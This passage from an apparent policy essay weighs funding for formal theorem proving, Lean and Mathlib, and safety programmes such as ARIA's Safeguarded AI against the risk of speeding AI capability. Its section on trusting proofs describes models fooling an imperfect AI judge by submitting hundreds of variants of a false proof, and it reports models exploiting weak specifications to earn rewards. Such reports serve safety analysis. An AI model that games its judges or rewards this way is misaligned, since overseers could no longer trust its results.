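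This was quick partly because people had done the delicate work earlier. Loeffler and Stoll added the zeta function and a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib more than a year before anyone had a proof (*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 2025). Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the definition, so nobody had to wonder whether Claude had chosen a convenient one.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of another proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading the draft for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that within about eight hours of the posting, several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Informal models can evidently be very useful for finding problems in arguments, including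 those that nobody is ready to formalize.

### Trusting a proof without trusting its author

Once a computer has checked a formal proof, nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it, which is the advantage Omohundro relied on. An informal proof needs a reader to check it, and a capable AI may be able to fool that reader.

Suppose another AI judges informal proofs and catches 99 of every 100 false ones. That sounds reliable, but a model could write 500 versions of the same false proof. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is

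$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%.$$

Reinforcement learning against an imperfect judge can teach a model to write convincing mistakes, even without any intent to deceive. A bug-free Lean kernel would reject a flawed proof however many versions the model tried. In Seed-Prover 1.5, an AI judge scores the Lean outlines during training, but its mistakes can only waste time because the kernel must still accept the finished proof.

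The advantage depends on people knowing what the theorem states. Buzzard's post on Xena about checking Lean proofs gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false. It says that $a^n + b^n \ne c^n$ for all natural numbers when $n$ is at least 3, and Lean counts zero as a natural number, so $a = b = c = 0$ is a counterexample. A Lean expert would spot this at once. Larger statements are much harder to check:

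- A proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.
- The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully.
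- In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did.

An untrusted author could hide a mistake in any of these places. The 5,600 lines are far fewer than the 250,000 lines of library code that Axiom's statement imports, so formal proof still saves a lot of reading. But somebody has to read the definitions before anyone can rely on the proof without trusting the AI.

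### Can the two be advanced separately?

Even if formal proof is safer, the systems of 2025 and 2026 make it difficult for a funder to advance it without also advancing general reasoning. Seed-Prover's Lean specialist solved 359 Putnam problems alone, and the full system, guided by informal proofs, solved 580. The full system also used more computing, so the informal proofs can't be credited with the whole difference. Still, the team found it more efficient to have the informal prover look for false lemmas than to use the formal one. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, similarly observe that recent AI results often pair a generative search with formalization, which is why they don't expect informal AI's successes to make formal verification obsolete.

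Formal proving, however, depends more on informal reasoning than the reverse. Better informal reasoning quickly leads to better formal proofs, because a general model can supply the ideas and, increasingly, the Lean code. There is much less evidence that training in Lean improves general reasoning, and specialising in Lean has damaged other abilities in some open models. So a funder can probably support a narrow prover without adding much to general capability. But a narrow prover no longer adds much to formal proof either, unless it is far cheaper to run than the general models.

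*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, raises a broader worry. He argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. If he is right, the danger lies in the training method, and it matters little whether the model practises on Lean or on something else with a clear score. AI research gives slower and noisier feedback than Lean's kernel does, which weakens the argument. Still, a funder should consider what the field could learn about training from a project, because a better method for training agents over long tasks could spread to other work even if the prover itself only writes Lean.

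### How much certainty is worth

Some people think certainty adds little to mathematics itself. Maier stresses that mathematics is a body of explanations that others can build on, and that currently nobody can explain the Riemann proof from beginning to end. According to Torres's summary, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects the proof to stand but doubts that 17 million lines of Lean will satisfy mathematicians, and thinks extracting the ideas will take years. Terence Tao ranks new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they are, with the Lean-only proof at the bottom.

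Informal AI proofs may also be reliable enough for most purposes. The three retractions from OpenAI's October release amount to less than 1 per cent of the roughly 400 papers that came without Lean code. The papers probably contain more undiscovered errors, but mathematicians have always tolerated some mistakes in the literature, and they usually discover the important ones when they try to use a result.

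Hales (2026) takes the opposite view in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Hales cares most about the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization".

For safety, Hales's priority seems the better guide. An argument that a system is safe might depend on 50 results. If each has a 99 per cent chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is about 61 per cent. People can't count on discovering a mistake through use, because the first sign of it might be an accident. Understanding also matters, as the unreadable proof about natural latents showed. A readable informal proof is more useful to alignment theorists than a correct one that nobody can follow.

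### Comparing the investments

The judgements in this table are rough, and the entries on capability are the least certain.

| Investment | Use for safety | Added general capability | What companies already do |
|---|---|---|---|
| General models that write informal proofs | Broad: new theory, criticism of arguments, ideas for formal proofs | High | Nearly all frontier work |
| Specialised formal provers | Checked proofs of statements that people have got right | Probably low, unless the training methods spread | A lot, and general models now compete with them |
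| Autoformalization of proofs | Turns an informal result into a checked one | Low to moderate | A lot; Navier–Stokes took 17 hours |
| Vetted definitions and faithful statements | Needed before anyone can rely on a formal result | Low | Much generation, little human checking |
| Proof checkers and comparison tools | Protects every formal result, whoever produced it | Very low | Some, alongside Lean's own developers and volunteers |

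General models are the weakest choice for a funder who worries about capabilities. They have the widest use for safety, but a grant would be tiny compared with what companies spend, and any progress it made would speed up the most hazardous part of AI development. Specialised provers were a more reasonable choice in 2024, when nobody knew that general models would learn to write Lean so well.

The strongest case for investing in formal mathematics is for libraries and checkers. They make existing provers more useful, so in the accounting rule they can have a large $m_v$ and a small $m_c$, though not zero, because a better library also makes provers stronger. Seed-Prover 1.5 searched Mathlib about ten times per attempt on the graduate problems, compared with once or twice on Putnam problems, and its developers partly blame gaps in Mathlib for its difficulties with the hardest mathematics.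 But a better library mainly helps with formal proof, which is what a safety-minded funder wants to improve.

Careful human review also costs little compared with discovery. At a hypothetical rate of 200 lines a day, one expert could read Axiom's 5,600 lines of definitions in 28 working days, while OpenAI's search for a single theorem cost millions of dollars. Simply producing more Lean code would be a poor use of the money. Avigad and colleagues think a coordinated effort to formalize mathematics could greatly expand discovery, but that a bad one would waste resources and probably do lasting damage.

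A safety funder also has little reason to start by formalizing finite simple groups. Missing definitions stopped the undergraduate who tried to prepare alignment theory for capable provers. Carefully reviewed definitions of objects such as Nash equilibria would let researchers use whichever prover is best at the time to work on their questions, and would do little to help a company train a more capable model.

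## Who pays for AI mathematics, and would it advance without them?

Most funders of AI mathematics want new theorems, a product to sell, or both, and safety is at most one of several reasons. Whether their money makes AI safer or more dangerous depends partly on how much of the work would have happened without it.

### The AI for Math Fund

The AI for Math Fund gets its money from XTX Markets, which the billionaire Alex Gerko founded. Bloomberg Law's *Billionaire Gerko's XTX Markets Pours Millions Into AI for Math* (2024) reported a donation of $9.2 million when the fund launched in December 2024. The ultimate goal was a digital assistant for mathematicians, like the ones programmers already had. The fund received 280 applications, and according to the University of Cambridge, so many were good that XTX doubled its contribution to $18 million. In September 2025, 29 projects, about one in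 ten of those that applied, won grants averaging roughly $620,000.

In March 2026 the fund added $13.5 million, bringing its total to $31.5 million. Of the new money, $10.5 million is for another round of grants and $3 million is for micro-grants and field-building (Renaissance Philanthropy, 2026). (The announcement is dated March 2025, but this must be a slip, because it describes the 2025 winners and a deadline in March 2026.) Grants in the new round range from $100,000 to $1 million. At the earlier average grant size, the round would support about 17 projects. The fund plans to make decisions in August 2026 and requires winners to make all code, data and results public (Renaissance Philanthropy, *AI for Math Fund*). It also offered students $20,000 to $30,000 to spend ten weeks of the summer with the first winners, which is the sort of recruitment the fund's critics had worried about.

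The fund's list of winners gives 28 titles. Titles are only a rough guide to what a project does, but they divide approximately like this:

| Kind of work | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proof search, tactics and help with writing proofs | 9 | Copilots for Isabelle |
| Datasets and benchmarks | 4 | A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements |
| Libraries and links between mathematical tools | 4 | Domain Specific Documentation for Mathlib |
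| Autoformalization | 1 | Document-Level Autoformalization |
| Code verification | 1 | Large Language Models for Lattice-Theoretic Reasoning of Reactive Programs |
| Other, or unclear from the title | 9 | Sketchpad |

Provers and tools for writing proofs form the largest group of projects. Copilots for Isabelle has about $1 million in funding, according to the University of Sheffield's *Sheffield to lead $1M project on AI-powered theorem proving*. Another project, Renaissance Philanthropy's *Vellum*, uses a language model that plans a proof and calls on several proof assistants and automatic solvers to carry it out. One library project will connect Mathlib to a large database of objects from number theory, according to MIT News.

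Only one project is plainly about software, and it is small. The University of York's *Researchers receive £114k For new AI project* (2025) explains that the project will use AI to prove conjectures that engineers rely on when they check that software, such as a robot's, behaves as intended. The grant is about $154,000, less than 1 per cent of the first round, although the fund had invited tools for producing verifiable code. That share understates what the fund does for verification, because better proof search also helps with proofs about programs. The engineers who verified seL4, for example, wrote their proof in Isabelle. Still, the list of projects suggests that the money will not mainly make software safer.

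### Lean and its library

Most of the winners use Lean. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, found that 17 of the 29 project abstracts mention it (Morrison (2025), in *AI for Math fund projects*, a discussion among Lean users). Gerko also funded Lean directly, with a personal gift of $10 million in 2025.

Half of Alex Gerko's $10 million gift went to Lean FRO, to make Lean easier to use with ordinary language and to connect formal with informal mathematics. The other half went to Mathlib, to cover more mathematics and add definitions useful for programming. Volunteers built Mathlib but could no longer keep up with everything people wanted to add, so the new Mathlib Initiative hires professional reviewers. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* also gives a reason relevant to the safety dispute, that the work will provide data and infrastructure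 for future AI tools.

The Sloan Foundation, which also gave Lean FRO a grant, explains that such work needs donors because universities reward new results, and their usual structures and incentives do not suit the long job of building and maintaining a tool. A focused research organisation (the "FRO" in the name) is a nonprofit start-up that works on one such job for a few years.

XTX moved further into research in October 2026, when it gave £5 million for a laboratory under Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London. Imperial announced the grant in *£5 million grant to establish new laboratory for AI-assisted mathematics at Imperial* (2026). The laboratory aims to verify new results in Lean, write papers that make them accessible, and build free tools that help mathematicians understand difficult proofs.

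### DARPA and private investors

DARPA, which had paid hackers to attack a verified helicopter, opened a programme called expMath in April 2025. DARPA's *expMath* says mathematics advances slowly because people have to break each problem into useful lemmas by hand and then prove them. The programme aims to speed up both steps with "an AI co-author capable of proposing and proving useful abstractions". When possible applicants asked about uses in science, engineering or software, DARPA (2025) replied that the programme focuses on pure mathematics. One contract, worth $5 million, went to a UCLA team that includes Terence Tao.

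The expMath programme could add more to general AI capability than an ordinary prover would, even though its focus on pure mathematics sounds harmless. A system that proposes useful abstractions would practise the judgement that AI agents still seem to lack.

Harmonic, Axiom, Principia Labs, Math Inc. and Logical Intelligence presented their work to the programme's participants. Investors have put far more into such companies than donors have put into the field. Harmonic, which Robinhood's chief executive Vlad Tenev co-founded, announced in November 2025 that it had raised $295 million in total. Axiom began in the autumn of 2025 with $64 million. Both figures are a year old, so the current totals may be higher.

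These investors expect a return, and pure mathematics has few paying customers. In October 2026 Harmonic extended its prover, Aristotle, from mathematics to software and chip design, as KSL reported in *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*. The product translates C code into Lean and searches for a proof that the code has some property, and Lean checks every step. If a customer states the property in plain English, the AI also writes the theorem, which somebody still has to check. Harmonic's *Aristotle* lists a C library for arithmetic that became 31 to 38 per cent faster and still provably met the same specification. Commercial money is therefore paying for the code verification that the AI for Math Fund mostly left out.

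### Kalil's case for better reasoning and safer code

Tom Kalil of Renaissance Philanthropy presents better AI reasoning and safer code as benefits of AI mathematics, not as a choice between capability and safety. He named both at the fund's launch and again when Buzzard received a grant for a dataset. In *Generous donation to advance AI for mathematics*, Jasutan quotes Kalil's hope that AI and mathematics together will lead to new theorems, improve the reasoning of AI models and strengthen the security of hardware and software.

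Kalil argues in *Proof Positive* that AI that finds and checks proofs could correct mistakes that human readers miss in long proofs. The same tools could help programmers write code that nobody can hack, protect financial transactions, and make self-driving cars and aircraft controls safer. Kalil also expected AI to find flaws in encryption before attackers could exploit them, which closely matches what OpenAI and Anthropic say they did in 2026.

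This view is coherent, since a model that reasons better also writes better proofs. But Kalil counts better reasoning as a benefit in itself, and neither piece discusses whether it could be dangerous. He and the opponents of mathematical AI could therefore agree on what a grant would achieve and still disagree about whether to make it.

### What the money changes

OpenAI and Anthropic improve mathematical reasoning for their own reasons, on a scale that donors can't match. Willison estimates that OpenAI's September search, which settled Navier–Stokes, would have cost about $15 million at public prices, though OpenAI's real cost was probably lower. The $15 million estimate is nearly half of everything the AI for Math Fund has committed since 2024, and it excludes the cost of training the model.

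A small model shows why this matters. Suppose other people spend $S$ a year on some piece of work and would finish it in $T$ months. If a donor adds $g$ a year and the extra money is as effective as theirs, the work finishes sooner by

$$T\,\frac{g}{S+g}\ \text{months}.$$

Suppose companies spend $500 million a year on provers that would take 24 months to develop. If the AI for Math Fund had spent its whole first round on provers, at $9 million a year for two years, they would have been ready about 13 days sooner. Now suppose a library of definitions would also take 24 months, with everyone else spending $5 million a year on it. If a donor added $2.5 million a year, the library would be ready eight months sooner. The $500 million figure and the figures for the library are invented.

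According to the additionality argument, a grant for provers probably changes little for either safety or capability, because companies already spend heavily on them, while a grant for libraries or specifications may change much more. A company will pay to specify its own product, but a public specification of a widely used file format helps thousands of companies, and each would rather another company paid for it.

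Timing strengthens the case against prover grants. Kalil thought AI was years away from producing new proofs at the frontier of mathematics. The first grants were for up to two years, so some will run until autumn 2027, about a year after an Anthropic model formalized Fermat's Last Theorem.

The fund's preference for projects that would not happen under business as usual is the right test, but it is hard to apply when business as usual changes every few months. The fund could check whether its grants made a difference by following up on the about 250 applications it rejected. If most of the rejected projects that came close to winning went ahead anyway, or if a company soon made them unnecessary, the grants probably changed little. The comparison would be imperfect because the winners were presumably better projects to begin with, but it would cost the fund little.

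The think tank IFP proposes the Infinity Project, in which the US government would spend $112.5 million over five years to formalize all of mathematics. IFP argues that industry is unlikely to do this because mathematics has no direct commercial value and because the work needs the cooperation and trust of mathematicians in every field. The first reason has become less convincing. The same proposal lists Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI as investors in the area, and companies have since formalized some of the hardest proofs in mathematics. The second reason is stronger, because a company can generate millions of lines of Lean without persuading anyone that its definitions are right.

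Companies are now paying for a little of that human work too. In October 2026 the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians deal with AI. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) links the effort to anger among mathematicians. OpenAI had just published its 722 papers, which came from attempts at about 4,000 problems, according to *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. OpenAI is giving $5 million plus models and computing, while Anthropic's $5 million is partly computing and access to Claude. The money will pay for workshops and conferences where mathematicians check and explain AI's results. 凤凰网 also reports Tao's view that proofs are becoming abundant while people's ability to verify and understand them may not keep up. If so, donors can still make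 a difference to checking and understanding, even with the companies' contribution.

### Open tools feed every laboratory

A grant that makes a large difference to Lean or Mathlib may also speed up provers, which is awkward for the additionality argument. Companies train on open datasets and use open proof checkers to score their models' attempts. In the example above, the library grant brought the library forward by eight months, and the prover grant brought provers forward by 13 days. If a tenth of those eight months carried over to provers, the library grant would speed up provers more than the prover grant did, for less money.

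Donors who supported Lean for the sake of mathematics may well have done more for AI provers than those who later funded provers directly. AlphaProof, Seed-Prover 1.5 and Aristotle all depend on Lean, and most of the library that made Lean useful came from volunteers' work and donors' money. A company could have written its own kernel fairly cheaply, but it would have struggled to recreate years of careful, unpaid work by mathematicians.

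The AI for Math Fund's requirement to publish everything has the same effect. Jasutan writes that Buzzard's team will formally state hundreds of theorems from recent journals, and describes the result as training data that AI systems need. The dataset will be much smaller than a 17-million-line proof, but it could be more useful to a company than its size suggests because the problems are hard and their solutions can be checked automatically.

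Two things limit the harm. The funding first helps AI with formal proof, and there is little evidence that practice in Lean improves general reasoning. Companies can also now produce much of their own formal data, so another open dataset changes less than it would have in 2022. Some help to companies is unavoidable, because a donor who wants the public to be able to check an AI's proofs must also let the company that built the AI see the checker.

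But different kinds of infrastructure help different people. A new collection of unsolved problems is most useful to people training provers. A professional reviewer who finds a wrong definition in Mathlib helps everyone who relies on a proof that uses it, and gives companies very little new to train on. Gerko's gift to Mathlib paid partly for such reviewers, so relative to how much it improves provers, it probably does more for trust in proofs than a dataset of the same price would.

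## How safety-motivated funders have chosen

A funder whose purpose is safety has to decide whether better provers make AI safer, while a donor who cares mainly about mathematics can support Lean without answering that question. The best-documented case is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government created to fund ambitious research. In 2024 ARIA planned to fund AI that could prove things about other AI. It dropped that part of the plan in 2025 because it expected companies to build most of that technology anyway.

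### The original plan

Dalrymple, the programme's first director, proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that works out the consequences of an autonomous AI agent's possible actions and keeps the agent within agreed limits. Under the plan ARIA first published in February 2024, frontier models would help experts write a mathematical model of, say, a power grid. Some adapted versions of these models would search for proofs about the grid's behaviour, and others would serve as controllers that are easy to verify.

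The programme had three parts, each designed to refute a common objection to provable safety.

| Part | Objection | What ARIA did with it later |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding: modelling languages, proof checkers and other tools | Nobody can formally specify what it means to be safe in the real world | Expanded it |
| Machine learning: training AI to model, prove and control | Provably safe systems could not compete economically | Cancelled it in 2025 |
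| Applications: for example power grids, supply chains and clinical trials | Nobody would use such systems even if they existed | Redirected it to cybersecurity in 2026 |

ARIA recognised the dual-use problem from the beginning and planned to contain the capability it was speeding up. Anyone would be free to use the tools, but a single British organisation would do the machine-learning work privately, under strict confidentiality agreements to stop even its algorithmic ideas from leaking. ARIA reasoned that success would make accidents less likely but would also "substantially facilitate AI misuse". A board would decide what to release, and its only mission would be to ensure that the benefits substantially exceeded the risks.

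ARIA also hoped the plan would lead governments and companies to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the most dangerous period was over. It modelled this as a game between two players, each choosing between restricted and unrestricted AI. ARIA thought people believed that the restricted path would take 30 years of research and provide only 3 per cent of unrestricted AI's economic value in the meantime, so nobody would want an agreement. A successful programme would change those beliefs to 13 years and 6 per cent, which would make cooperation a rational choice.

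The number of years matters much more than the percentage. Suppose unrestricted AI would bring the same benefit every year for ever. A player who gets a fraction $\alpha_0$ of that benefit for $T$ years, and all of it afterwards, keeps a share

$$\alpha = \alpha_0\,(1-\gamma^T) + \gamma^T$$

of the total value, where $\gamma$ is what a pound received next year is worth today. With a discount rate of 5.33 per cent (the US federal funds rate when ARIA did its analysis), the player keeps 23 per cent in the pessimistic case and 54 per cent in the hopeful one. Cutting the wait to 13 years while leaving the interim benefit at 3 per cent already brings the share to 52 per cent. So the plan depended on convincing people that the wait could be short, and even in the hopeful case they would have had to hold back until the late 2030s.

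### Cancelling the machine-learning work

ARIA chose the machine-learning organisation in stages. It first offered up to five teams funding for three and a half months to prepare full proposals, which it invited in June 2025. One non-profit would then receive £18 million, about 30 per cent of the whole budget.

Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told two colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose nobody. Dalrymple recounts in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the agency's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive soon agreed.

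The last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and METR's measurements showed the same trend. A dedicated team looked much less valuable now that many of the capabilities it would develop seemed likely to "come online soon by default". ARIA acted on this additionality argument before it had awarded the main grant. Splitting the award into phases made it easy to change course.

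A year later, the decision looks right on provers. £18 million is about $24 million at the exchange rate implied by Kumar's figures below. That is not much more than OpenAI's September search would have cost at public prices. A new organisation with that budget would have had to compete with general models that were soon formalizing famous theorems.

The case for cancelling the rest of the work is weaker. The organisation would also have built AI that turns experts' knowledge into world models, and it would have trained controllers to be easy to verify. Companies have strong reasons to improve general reasoning but much less reason to make a grid controller that is easy to verify, and neural networks remain hard to verify. Dalrymple expected "many" of the capabilities to arrive by default, but the ones that companies neglect may have been the best reason to fund the team.

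ARIA moved the £18 million to tools. This was close to what critics of the AI for Math Fund had recommended in December 2024, which was to build the safety tools and add provers once they existed. But ARIA did so because provers were being developed quickly, whereas the critics didn't want anyone to speed up their development.

### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, is now its director. In the revised thesis that ARIA published in May 2026, Ammann says the programme changed course because of the pace of AI progress and because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. It now aims to make society more resilient to AI that has no gatekeeper.

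ARIA also gives a related reason for cancelling the next round of grants for uses such as power grids. These projects were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to offer AI than a general-purpose chatbot, on the assumption that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available. According to ARIA, AI progress has proved that assumption wrong. A gatekeeper around one model offers little protection if anyone can download another that is dangerous.

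Cybersecurity suited the new aim. Dalrymple had already argued in November 2025 that less time remained to make a difference and that results come faster in information technology than in physical industries. Dalrymple's leading idea was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now connect over the internet instead of dedicated wires. By May 2026 there was also more evidence of the threat. In its call for proposals, ARIA cites one Claude model that found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks and another that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

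The call offered £20 million and rests on the claim that defenders have the natural advantage in "pure cyber", attacks that consist only of sending bits through wires. Such an attack needs software to do something its designers did not intend. If the designers can specify everything the software may do and prove that it does nothing else, attackers have no unintended behaviour to exploit. ARIA excludes deceived employees, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels from this claim. It estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect verification everywhere would leave most of that cost, and attackers would probably shift to the methods that still worked.

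ARIA planned to give three to six "blue teams" about £2.5 to £3.5 million each to build and verify software in eight-week cycles. A team builds for six weeks, a separate red team attacks for one, and the last week is for reviewing the design and the next target. Frequent review makes sense when AI's abilities change every few months. The red team has to attack every blue team's system in the same week, whereas the hackers in DARPA's HACMS programme had six weeks to attack one helicopter. A system that survives has therefore passed a fairly short test, although the red team can use AI and watch the blue teams' work throughout.

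In 2024 ARIA wanted to pay for new AI capabilities, but it now pays teams to use capabilities that companies sell. It expects each team to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. Over the roughly eight cycles between September 2026 and November 2027, that is up to £1.6 million, about half of a typical grant. This extra demand is far too small to affect how fast the companies advance.

By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, with targets ranging from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices, and it was still accepting applications. The projects have just begun, so there is no evidence yet that they work. The new plan also depends on general AI safety. Ammann notes that AI agents can be useful in verification without being trusted blindly, but that their usefulness still depends on how reliable and aligned they are. The programme is therefore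 monitoring whether frontier models are likely to stay reasonably steerable until 2030.

### Should companies train on the tools?

The expanded toolkit includes languages for describing systems, a database for proofs and specifications, and ways for people to review what AI agents produce. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the theory teams, which are meant to produce one dissertation-length definition of the languages. Most of the projects are about the mathematics of uncertain and interacting systems. A company is unlikely to develop this mathematics just to improve its benchmark score.

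The database has more direct uses for AI companies. Existing proof software was designed for people, and ARIA wants a replacement for large numbers of AI agents working at once. The proof checker might run next to the language model, so that an agent could propose a step and have it checked almost immediately. This would help engineers verify large systems, and is also close to what a company would want for reinforcement learning.

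ARIA will release its toolkit as open source "so frontier AI labs can use it to advance formal reasoning capabilities". Labs need new and difficult training tasks, and verifying a firewall or a cryptographic protocol would provide them. A proof also has to cover every case, so a reward based on proofs is harder to cheat than one based on tests. Dalrymple calls this a "win-win", because models that become skilled with ARIA's tools will make those tools more valuable to everyone else.

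Critics who regard mathematical AI as capabilities research would dispute one of the two wins, because ARIA would be giving a supply of hard tasks with reliable scores to the companies whose progress worries them most. Verifying a firewall is also closer to ordinary software engineering than solving olympiad problems is, so the skills may transfer more easily to other work. Critics could add that in 2024 ARIA wanted to keep AI that was good at such proofs in a secure organisation, and that it now hopes every leading company will train such AI.

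ARIA can reply that it always intended to publish the tools, and that keeping the machine-learning work secret no longer protects anything if companies will reach the same capabilities anyway. This is reasonable, but hard to reconcile with the hope of a win-win. Dalrymple thinks the toolkit could be "invaluable" to AI companies. If so, it may speed them up, and they would not have gained all the capabilities it adds without it.

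The best defence is that the two effects differ in additionality. Companies will improve general reasoning whether or not ARIA publishes anything, but they may never teach their models to use ARIA's languages unless ARIA makes it easy. In the accounting rule, $a_c$ would then be low and $a_v$ high. Alignment may also benefit, since a model that can't earn rewards by cheating gets less practice at it. Nobody has measured this benefit or the difference in additionality. The alignment benefit also depends on good specifications. In Tan's experiments, models learned to exploit weak ones even though every proof was valid.

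ARIA could reduce the risk by releasing its tools but only a few example training tasks, keeping the rest for testing. Other people need access to the checker and the languages to trust a proof, but they don't need thousands of ready-made exercises with automatic scoring. This would slow companies down only a little, since they could still generate their own tasks, but it would hardly inconvenience the programme's users.

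ARIA has also made smaller grants. Its *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 projects with budgets of up to £500,000, including FV-Spec, a large benchmark for software verification, and another benchmark called SFBench. Engineers can use a benchmark to learn which provers they can rely on, but developers can also use it as a training target.

### What Coefficient Giving has paid for

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety. In early 2025 it invited proposals for technical research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) describes 21 research areas, most of which involve testing language models for bad behaviour or studying how they work internally. Neither theorem proving nor formal verification is among the 21 areas.

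Open Philanthropy said the list favoured areas its staff knew well and was not a ranking of the most important research, so the omission of formal verification does not show a judgement against provers. It also expected to fund some work outside the list. It marked three areas for which it would have a high bar, including new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, but gave no reason for leaving out formal verification.

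Open Philanthropy's detailed guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), says that questions about current language models are best answered by thorough experiments "wherever possible", rather than by "doing math or theorizing". Open Philanthropy makes an exception for questions that experiments can't settle, such as those that require searching every possible input. It also expects theory to matter more as AI becomes more capable and people have more reason to distrust what AI tells them.

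Open Philanthropy favoured work on estimating the probability of very rare failures from a model's internal workings, which shares an aim with Guaranteed Safe AI. Suppose a model does something terrible on one input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing it, but a company with billions of users would encounter it quickly. An estimate of that probability is weaker than a proven upper limit, but researchers can attempt one for a large network, for which proofs are out of reach. Formal proof has a minor role in the guide. Open Philanthropy was interested in testing whether people who understand a small network in more detail can write shorter proofs about its behaviour.

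The 2025 call was only part of Coefficient Giving's work. The funder made more than $150 million in technical AI safety grants that year, according to *Coefficient Giving*, a fellowship advertisement from MATS. It later granted Resolution $160 million, about as much as the minimum reported for all of 2025. Coefficient Giving has clearly not avoided mathematics, though this money pays for alignment research that can use mathematical AI.

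### Should charity pay for Lean proofs?

Much smaller funding requests raise the same question. Rajarshi, the mathematician in Bonn who wanted more formal proofs as training data, asked for a $5,000 stipend over six months to train 15 to 20 graduate mathematicians to write Lean, since very few people know both Lean and graduate mathematics. Rajarshi argued that hardly any formal proofs exist beyond undergraduate level and that synthetic data fails for graduate mathematics.

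A commenter who asked what a Lean-proving AI would be for also doubted that charity should pay for it. Start-ups such as Axiom and Harmonic already work on AI that writes Lean, and they don't seem to do it for safety. Effective altruists, who try to give where money does the most good, often look for neglected problems, and the commenter didn't see why this one needed non-profit money. The commenter did not rule out that Lean could reduce the risk from advanced AI, but thought Rajarshi had not yet made the case.

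The commenter was right about training data. Rajarshi expected industry partners to pay for the training programme, which suggests that companies would value the results. Charitable funders would have more reason to support the same workshop if it taught mathematicians to check definitions and theorem statements.

The Manifund proposal to formalize safety theory in Lean is closer to this. The applicant wants people to write the theorem statements, because AI can't yet reliably state a theorem faithfully, and using Lean somewhere in a project "does not protect you from slop". The method works best when the statement is short and the proof is long. The conjectures could be saved until someone has enough AI computing power to work on them, so the project would prepare for better provers without building one.

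### How much safety money there is

In May 2026 Kumar put total investment in infrastructure that could turn AI's mathematical ability into safety at roughly $105 to 145 million, across four organisations. These were ARIA; the verification company Theorem; Fulcrum, which works on getting the best results out of models; and Convergent Research, which was setting up an organisation to generate specifications.

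An AI model produced that estimate, and Kumar does not show how the model reached it. It includes Safeguarded AI's entire budget of $79 million, although some of that money pays for social science and for applications of existing methods. The other three would together account for only $26 to 66 million. The estimate also leaves out Resolution's grant, which is larger than the estimated total. The order of magnitude may still be right, and the total is small compared with private investment, since Harmonic alone has raised more than twice as much.

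Kumar called the total minuscule compared with the new philanthropic money that people expected soon, which Kumar put at $37 to 100 billion a year. Even the highest estimate for the four organisations is less than 0.5% of $37 billion. But Kumar thinks the real constraints are shortages of talent and of organisations that can use money well. ARIA's experience partly supports this view. It had £18 million ready for one machine-learning organisation, but Dalrymple still expected to choose none of the applicants, though mainly because the work had become less valuable.

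### Provers, complements and abstention

A safety funder can pay for provers, pay for things that make provers more useful for safety, or stay out of the field. The table sorts the documented choices into these three groups.

| Choice | Funder | What the money pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Provers | ARIA, as planned until November 2025 | A secure organisation to train AI that models, proves and controls |
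| Complements to provers | ARIA since then | Open tools, theory and verified security software |
| Complements to provers | Convergent Research, according to Kumar | A new organisation for generating specifications |
| Complements to provers | Beneficial AI Foundation | Its share of the effort to verify Signal |
| Complements to provers | Coefficient Giving, through Resolution | Alignment research that can use mathematical AI |
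| No dedicated funding | Coefficient Giving in its 2025 call | Mostly experiments on language models and interpretability |

Open Philanthropy never said that it was avoiding provers because of their dangers, so the last row is not abstention in the critics' sense. ARIA came closest to the critics' argument when it planned to keep its machine-learning work secret, but it was still willing to fund that work. It withdrew the money because it expected companies to do much the same work anyway.

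ARIA has consistently acted on the view that provers will be built anyway, so its move away from them is only weak evidence that it has come to share the critics' fears. A funder who thought provers were dangerous would also hesitate to give AI companies open tools and training tasks that help to build them. One who expects provers to arrive regardless has much less reason to hesitate, and could start funding them again if companies lost interest.
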